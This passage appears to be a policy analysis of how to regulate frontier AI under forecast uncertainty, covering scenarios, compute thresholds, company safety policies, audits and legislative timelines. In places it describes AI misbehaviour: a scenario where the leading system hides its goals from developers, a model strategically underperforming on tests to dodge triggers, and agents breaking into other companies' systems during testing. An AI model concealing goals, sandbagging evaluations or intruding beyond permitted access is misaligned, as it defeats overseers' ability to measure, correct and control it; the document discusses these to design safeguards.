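| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Even at a capability score of 1, AI is much better than it was in 2026. At 3, it matches the average person at most cognitive tasks, and at 5 it outperforms experts at almost all of them. The scenarios have no probabilities attached and include no action by the UK government, so that officials can add their own policy and see what changes.

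To stress-test a policy, officials go through the scenarios one at a time. They ask what would become easier or harder, who would gain or lose, and where the policy would fail. They then look for actions that help in several scenarios and for signs that would show which future is approaching. The official's planned duties on AI developers would do quite differently across the five:

- In Slow Burn, defences mostly keep up with attacks, so strict duties may cost more than they prevent.
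- In Open Frontier, Chinese open-weight models are the standard choice outside the United States and Europe, and users can easily remove their safeguards. Duties on developers would miss much of the danger.
- In Augmented Growth, allied countries share safety standards, which makes her rule easier to enforce, though it is hard to confirm that every country complies.
- In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate. She would know whom to regulate, but a smaller country would have little power over them.
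- In Take-Off, the leading system hides its goals from its developers. A trigger based on test results might never take effect.

Stronger defences for hospitals and power companies would help in all five scenarios, so the official can start on them without knowing which scenario is most likely. The duties she would place on developers need additions for Open Frontier and Take-Off, such as a way to respond to models released abroad and inspections that don't rely only on a model's behaviour in tests.

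The Government Office for Science recommends two other exercises. In backcasting, officials describe the future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. In the second, they test a plan against shocks, for example by asking what would happen if safety checks agreed with companies failed because nobody can evaluate a general-purpose system in all its uses.

In every scenario in the set, AI outperforms experts in cybersecurity by 2030, so the official would have to write her own scenario to explore what happens if that ability arrives late. The UK's health department narrowed the range further by assuming high capability and using only the last three scenarios. This helped the department concentrate on how hospitals would cope with advanced AI, but those scenarios couldn't show which plans would waste money if progress slowed.

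Lempert and colleagues argue that any small set of scenarios is arbitrary and that scenario planning has no systematic way to compare policies. These general criticisms apply here too. Scenarios are good at exposing weaknesses that a table of losses would miss, such as a trigger that a deceptive system can avoid, but officials still need one of the other methods to choose a policy.

### Precaution against irreversible harm

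Many people think governments should take special care to avoid permanent harms. Under a well-known version of this precautionary principle, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

The argument depends on whether mistakes can be corrected. A government that delays a technology can end the delay if the danger turns out to be imaginary, and people still get most of the benefits later. If it allows the technology and humanity dies out or permanently loses control, nobody can reverse the decision, and anything learned afterwards comes too late to change it. Collingridge's preference for decisions that are easy to correct therefore supports caution about irreversible steps, including smaller ones such as publishing a dangerous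 model's weights.

### The cost of delay

Delay can also cause permanent harm, because people die while they wait for better medicine. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", in this case ageing and disease. Considering only the interests of people alive now, he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

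Suppose a person can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence and another 1,400 years if it arrives safely. Developing it then raises her life expectancy as long as the risk of catastrophe is below about 97 percent. If she could expect only another 80 years with safe superintelligence, the limit would fall to 50 percent. Bostrom's more elaborate models allow for progress in safety and for extra years being worth less to someone who already has many. Under many parameter settings, the best policy in these models is to move quickly towards superintelligence.

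Even on these terms, a delay can be worthwhile if it makes AI safer. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population. If superintelligence could have saved all of them, a one-year delay would save lives on average if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.75 percentage points. The case for speed depends on how much safety researchers could reduce that risk in a year, which is also disputed.

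The larger objection is that Bostrom's calculation leaves out future generations, whom extinction would prevent from existing. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* acknowledges that deciding which timing is best overall would require considering other important factors. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper argues that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems and has almost no relevance for policy. The reply there is that concern for people now alive may be one part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth working out. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

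Bostrom's argument is a good reason to count the benefits that a rule delays. It is a much weaker objection to the official's rule, because requiring companies to contain models that can break into networks need not delay medical research by much.

### Errors that early rules entrench

Early rules may also be badly designed and hard to remove, which is one side of the evidence dilemma. Companies build products around the rules, and firms that can afford to comply may defend the rules because they keep out competitors.

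Suppose strict rules would stay in force for years after everyone knew they were unnecessary, which raises their loss in the table's late case from 20 to 35. Strict rules then become the best choice when the chance of early arrival reaches 55 percent, rather than 42 percent. This entrenchment weakens the case for strict rules now, but it does not support waiting, because preparing still has the smallest maximum regret.

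Supporters of early rules reply that governments can write them to expire or to take effect only after a specified trigger. They add that rules covering only the most dangerous systems leave less to undo. These replies are fairly convincing for duties to report or test, which a government can drop without much damage. They are weaker for rules that determine who may enter the market, because repealing the law can't create the companies it kept from starting.

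### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

If a possible disaster is bad enough, it can dominate an expected-value calculation however unlikely it is. Suppose the chance of early arrival is one in a thousand, arrival is otherwise late, and a disaster is 500 times as bad as in the original table. The expected loss is then 25 under strict rules, 26.5 with preparation and 50 with waiting, so strict rules have the lowest expected loss. If the disaster is a thousand times worse still, the same is true even when the chance of early arrival is one in a million. Anyone could justify almost any rule by imagining a bad enough outcome. Minimax regret makes this problem worse because it does not account for how unlikely the outcome is.

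Ignoring probabilities below some limit is one response, but any limit is arbitrary and could exclude a large risk made up of many small ones. For example, a thousand separate dangers, each with a chance of one in 100,000, together carry a risk of about 1 percent, and a limit of one in 10,000 would exclude all of them.

A better response is to apply the same reasoning to both sides. Strict rules might also have a tiny chance of causing vast harm, for example by blocking a system that would have stopped a deadly pandemic. If the official includes such possibilities for every policy, the result depends on guesses that nobody can check. She should therefore include a possible harm in her calculation only if there is a plausible account of how it would happen and some evidence for each step.

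AI meets that standard better than most imagined disasters, because agents have already broken into real systems during tests. Experts' probability estimates are not tiny either. AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome is 10 percent, and even a tenth of that would easily justify cheap preparations.

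## Writing laws that adjust as abilities arrive

The official has decided to prepare now and tighten the rules if AI becomes dangerous. To write that into law, she can use thresholds, triggers, reviews, reporting duties and audits. Each of these depends on some forecast, even if it is meant to reduce the need for forecasting, and each fails differently when the forecast is wrong.

### The EU AI Act since 2021

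Lawmakers can build a forecast into a law without stating it. When the European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, it was in effect predicting that an AI system's danger would depend on its purpose. It sorted systems by what people use them for. It wanted to ban a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and to put strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, which have no single intended use.

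ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 made that prediction look wrong, because the same model could write a cover letter or help plan a crime. The Act was still unfinished, so negotiators were able to add rules for general-purpose models before reaching a deal in December 2023. If the EU had passed the Act in 2022, adding those rules would have required a second law.

The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. For models already on the market in August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

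The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The original dates relied on a forecast of when standards bodies would finish their work, which was also wrong.

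### Thresholds in computing power

The EU AI Act reserves its strictest duties for the most capable general-purpose models, which it identifies mainly by training compute. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then test the model for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

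Compute is a convenient measure because a developer can work it out before training ends, while the results of safety tests come later and people argue about them. But a fixed threshold assumes that a given ability will keep requiring about the same number of operations. Better algorithms steadily reduce that number. If efficiency triples every year, the operations needed after t years are

10²⁵ / 3ᵗ

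After three years, an ability that needed 10²⁵ operations needs 3.7 × 10²³. The table repeats the calculation with the lowest and highest yearly gains from the earlier estimate of algorithmic progress.

| Years later | Gain of 1.8 times a year | Gain of 3 times a year | Gain of 5.3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²³ |
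| 3 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²³ | 6.7 × 10²² |

The cost of reaching the ability falls even faster, because chips also get cheaper. If chips do 40 percent more computation per dollar each year, an ability that took a $50 million training run to reach would cost about $700,000 to reach three years later. Many more organisations could afford it, and none of them would cross the threshold.

In its guidelines, the Commission treats 10²³ operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose. With efficiency tripling every year, an ability that took 10²⁵ operations in December 2023, when negotiators agreed on that threshold, would take only 10²³ by early 2028. A model with that ability might then fall outside even the Act's basic duties for general-purpose models.

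The calculation may understate the problem. Developers can train a small model on the answers of a large one, which transfers some of the large model's ability with little computing power. They can also improve a model's answers by letting it work longer on each one, and the computing power this uses doesn't count as training.

Whether the EU should lower the threshold depends on its purpose. The Commission would have to cut it to a third every year to keep covering a particular ability, but raise it about fourfold a year, in line with the largest training runs, to cover only the frontier, where new dangers are most likely to appear. After three years the first approach gives 3.7 × 10²³ operations and the second 6.4 × 10²⁶, about 1,700 times as many, so a regulator who wants both kinds of protection needs two thresholds.

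The EU partly remedies this by using compute only as a first filter. The Commission can apply the strict duties to a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its test results or number of users, and the provider of a model above it can argue that the model isn't dangerous. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The revenue condition exempts small companies from those duties even if their models are dangerous.

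### When companies met their own danger thresholds

A trigger based on ability doesn't erode in this way, because it measures the ability the rule regulates. But it works only if tests detect that ability before it does damage and someone then acts on the results. The best evidence on both conditions comes from AI companies' voluntary safety policies.

OpenAI's policy has two danger levels, High and Critical. A model is roughly at the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for the unreleased GPT-6 Astra, and it paused any internal work on the model that was not done under stricter controls. On 1 September it named Astra its first Critical model. It then released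 a version that refuses advanced hacking requests and gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities.

OpenAI's voluntary threshold did lead to restrictions. But only seven months separated the two levels, less time than most legislatures need to pass a law. OpenAI's agents had also broken into other companies' systems during tests several weeks before OpenAI named Astra. OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and chose the response, so outsiders had to trust it at every stage.

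Anthropic has changed its safety commitments as it approached the thresholds they set. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 matched safeguards to levels of danger, and the company promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards but without the full definition of level 4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. The company later added that its current policy did define the abilities that would require level 4, but that policy still lacked the detailed warning tests included in the original promise.

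In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. There is a reasonable case for this change, because if the leading company stops alone, rivals who may be less careful will probably catch up within months. But the pledge was supposed to matter most when keeping it would put the company at a disadvantage. The official can take this as an argument for legislation, since a law that binds every developer in a market removes much of the competitive pressure to continue, though not the pressure from developers in other countries.

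### The dispute over a twofold speed-up

Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns automating AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways the company can meet it. The first is to have a model that could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is to observe or expect two years' worth of normal progress in one year, if AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase and the trend is likely to accelerate further.

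In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called a factor above two plausible.

METR saw the private version and calculated from its figures that one early indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its review, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had by 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. According to thezvi, Cotra, who works at METR,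 later concluded from its full assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's position then changed within weeks, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic disclosed |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | It had failed to identify one in time in the past, and might "imminently meet" the threshold |
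| 9 November | It did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, but was uncertain |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, judging by its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two statements can both be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian press report, likewise describes the decision as a reassessment of risk rather than a technical discovery.

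Nobody can measure the speed of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. METR's later estimate of 1.9 had a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If we treat that interval as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 40 percent chance that the true factor was above two. Whether such evidence meets a threshold depends on who has to prove what. A duty that starts once someone has shown a twofold speed-up would not have started in August. If the duty starts when a company can't rule one out, which is how OpenAI handled Astra that same month, Anthropic's private report would have been enough. Legislators should write the standard of proof into the law, because it can matter more than the number.

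A threshold defined by a year's progress also reacts slowly. If research suddenly doubled in speed, the average over the past 12 months would be only 1.5 times the old speed after six months, and would take a full year to reach twice the old speed. Counting expected progress avoids this delay. But outsiders then have to judge a forecast, and Zinner notes that Anthropic hasn't disclosed which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when.

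Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes Anthropic's plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens in its AI development by the time it reached the line. On 10 November the company was still "evaluating the implications". On 30 November it announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if its security was still not good enough. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that staff had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in the company's systems.

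These measures are substantial, and a six-week delay is expensive for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the delay as voluntary and proactive, and a company that chooses its response after meeting a threshold can choose a weaker one next time.

### Waiting periods and liability

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of those who build and govern it, and proposes five principles for legislation. A Japanese press report, Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), lists them. Companies at or near the frontier would have to assess risks when they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and again before release. They would also have to accept tests, audits and independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Authorities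 could stop the training or use of a model whose safeguards did not match its abilities.

Amodei also proposes a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The responsible agency could extend this period. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait, during which staff may still use the model for security and safety research.

Suppose a company puts a new model to work on its successor every 120 days. A rule requiring a 14-day wait before each model starts that work would lengthen the cycle to 134 days, so the company would produce about 10 percent fewer generations a year. A 90-day wait would mean 43 percent fewer. The real slowdown would be smaller, because people and older models would continue the research during the wait.

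A waiting period doesn't require predicting when any dangerous ability will arrive. But it relies on the forecast that danger will come mainly from AI improving AI, so it would do little about a model that is already good enough to attack a power company. A developer could also try to avoid the wait by splitting one large improvement into several small ones, unless the law measured the total gain since the last wait.

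Amodei also wants to preserve existing civil liability, so a company that follows every AI rule could still have to pay for damage its carelessness caused. Liability adjusts to new abilities without new legislation, because a court judges each case after the harm. But it works badly for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it owns and there may be no functioning court after a big enough catastrophe.

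### Review clauses and delegated powers

A review clause requires someone to re-examine a law at fixed intervals. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission must check the lists of banned and high-risk uses every year, and must evaluate the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years thereafter. Choosing the interval means forecasting how long the rules will stay adequate. If efficiency triples every year, the compute needed for a given ability falls 81-fold between four-year reviews.

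Each year from 2027, a California state agency must recommend updates to the definitions that determine which models and developers SB 53 covers. The legislature still has to pass any change, so even a good recommendation may have no effect.

Delegated powers are faster. The European Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold itself, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within three months, or six if they ask for more time. The main risk is that the Commission won't notice that a change is needed, or won't want a dispute with companies and their governments.

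EU law also limits delegated powers to the non-essential parts of a law. The Commission can adjust a number, but it almost certainly could not have used a delegated power to add general-purpose models to the AI Act's 2021 design. Delegation helps much more when lawmakers misjudge how fast a known ability will develop than when they misjudge which kind of system will be dangerous. Wider powers would help, but they would let unelected officials decide who has to follow the law.

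Lawmakers can also make a rule expire unless they renew it. This limits the harm from a rule that turns out to be unnecessary, but a deadlocked legislature may let a rule lapse just when it is most needed. A duty to contain dangerous models would therefore be better written to stay in force until lawmakers vote to end it.

### Duties that produce evidence

Some duties are worth imposing under nearly any forecast because they improve later forecasts. The simplest is to test models before release and publish how the tests were done, including whether the developer paid the testers, how much time and access the testers had, and whether they were free to report bad results. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether a test found no danger because the model is harmless or because the test was rushed.

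Reports of harm after an AI system's release are equivalent to reports of a drug's side effects. The law first has to specify who must report, what counts as an incident and who receives the report. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. It also requires large developers to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, which would otherwise stay out of public view.

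Independent researchers are another source of evidence, but many companies' terms of service forbid the tricks that researchers use to test a model's safeguards. In May 2024, 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for protection for good-faith research. US law already gives some similar protection to people who look for weaknesses in computer systems. A legal safe harbour for this research would cost little and wouldn't depend on any particular forecast.

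AI research automation needs a separate reporting duty, since the public can't see the models involved. METR's access at Anthropic suggests what a regulator could ask for. Brinsa considers the date an internal model became available to most employees one of the most useful facts, because it puts unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. A regulator could also require benchmark scores for those models, measures of algorithmic efficiency, a breakdown of computing power by type of work, and the company's own forecasts. Companies could submit this in confidence, which would answer Anthropic's argument that publishing it would help its competitors go faster.

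The regulator should ask for the underlying data as well as the company's summary. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, it found the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR judged the evidence in the report inadequate. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since.

A test written into law can also stop being informative. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's reading of the company's report, says that Anthropic's best tests of research tasks had saturated by the summer. A reporting duty should therefore specify the question companies must answer and let the regulator change the tests.

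### Independent audits

A company's reports are reliable only if the company is willing to be honest, so some lawmakers want outsiders to check them. Mother Jones reports slow progress toward requiring independent audits through state laws, agreements with the White House and negotiations in Congress. Legislators in states including Illinois and California have taken up the idea. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly audits, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed the following year, makes large developers describe how they use outside evaluators but doesn't require an audit.

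Critics object that evaluators depend on the companies they evaluate. Besides redacting METR's findings, Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data. METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. Anthropic has since promised six METR staff access similar to an employee's, but it can withdraw that access. Mother Jones contrasts this with the much stricter independence of bank examiners. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish replied in the statement published by ETV Bharat that METR was completely free to reach its own conclusions, and that reviewers with more access are better placed to point out such problems.

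METR's findings were unwelcome enough to suggest that it judged independently. But an evaluator who reached harsher conclusions might not be invited back, and other companies might not grant the same access. A law could solve this by giving auditors a right of entry and letting the regulator, rather than the company, choose them.

Mandatory audits also work only if auditors know what to look for. An accountant can check a balance against bank records, but no one has an equally reliable way to check that a model will not help an attacker. If auditing methods don't keep up with the models, an audit may give false assurance, and companies may cite it in their defence when something goes wrong. The official could reduce this risk by requiring auditors to state what they could not test.

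### Gamed, late or ignored triggers

A company can game a trigger by testing its model with poor software, training it to refuse the test tasks, or stopping development just below the threshold. A model might also strategically underperform on the tests. The regulator can respond by keeping the tests secret, running some of them itself with the best available software, and penalising companies that deliberately hold back. Using several different tests also makes gaming harder. If each of two independent tests misses a dangerous model 30 percent of the time, both miss it only 9 percent of the time. But if each gives a false alarm for 10 percent of safe models, 19 percent of safe models will trigger at least one.

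A measurement can come too late if the trigger for acting is set too close to the dangerous level. Suppose AI systems become dangerous when they can complete hacking tasks that take a professional 80 hours, and testing, deciding and installing safeguards takes 12 months in total. The trigger then has to be the level AI reaches 12 months before that point. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every eight months, AISI's upper bound for the doubling time in its hacking tests, that level is 28 hours. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the level is 8 hours. If an official chose 28 hours and AI improved at the faster rate, she would have less than six of the 12 months she needed.

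The safer choice is 8 hours, but if progress is slow, companies will pay for the safeguards for much longer than necessary. Using two triggers keeps that cost down, with the first requiring only testing and preparation and the second restricting use. Monitoring also has to cover the safeguards. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous use, had an 11-month gap that the company had not noticed at the time.

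The most serious objection is that governments will ignore a trigger when it becomes inconvenient. AI has already passed several famous milestones without much effect on policy, and Anthropic's pledge shows that a company can drop a commitment before having to keep it. A fully automatic trigger avoids the problem, but a faulty test could then shut down a harmless system. As a compromise, the law could start the duty by default and let a named official suspend it for a limited time, with published reasons, so that a government that wanted to ignore the evidence would have to do so openly.

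### The latest date to start

To find the latest date to start work on a law, an official can subtract the time legislation takes from the date she needs the law by. She should set the date she needs it by early enough that she can accept the remaining chance of the law being late. If the median forecast for a dangerous ability is 2031, a law timed for 2031 has a 50 percent chance of being late, so she should not use the median.

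The time from proposal to binding duties has varied a great deal.

| Law | First proposed | Duties bind frontier developers | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2026, when fines became possible | 63 months |

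California's 12 months are somewhat misleading, because the same senator had spent most of 2024 on the bill that the governor vetoed. The state needed almost two years, counting from that bill's introduction. The United States has no comparable federal law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that legislation in Congress has largely stalled, but this could change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Even then, the White House may resist.

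The next table gives the latest date to propose a law for each of three target dates.

| Law needed by | At California's pace | At New York's pace | At the EU's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | January 2027 | March 2026 | October 2022 |
| January 2031 | January 2030 | March 2029 | October 2025 |
| January 2039 | January 2038 | March 2037 | October 2033 |

In December 2026, an official who needs a law by the start of 2028 has about a month left to propose it if her legislature moves as fast as California's. At the EU's pace, a law proposed that month would not be enforceable until March 2032, more than a year too late even for a 2031 target.

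She can shorten the process by splitting her rule into two laws. A short first bill could require companies to contain dangerous models during training and testing, report incidents and internal models, and admit auditors. It could also give the regulator power to set and revise the tests. A second law could cover the disputed parts, such as who may sell a system that can break into networks, once the first had produced some evidence. If she puts everything into one bill, argument over the disputed parts could delay the containment duty until after the systems it is meant for have arrived.
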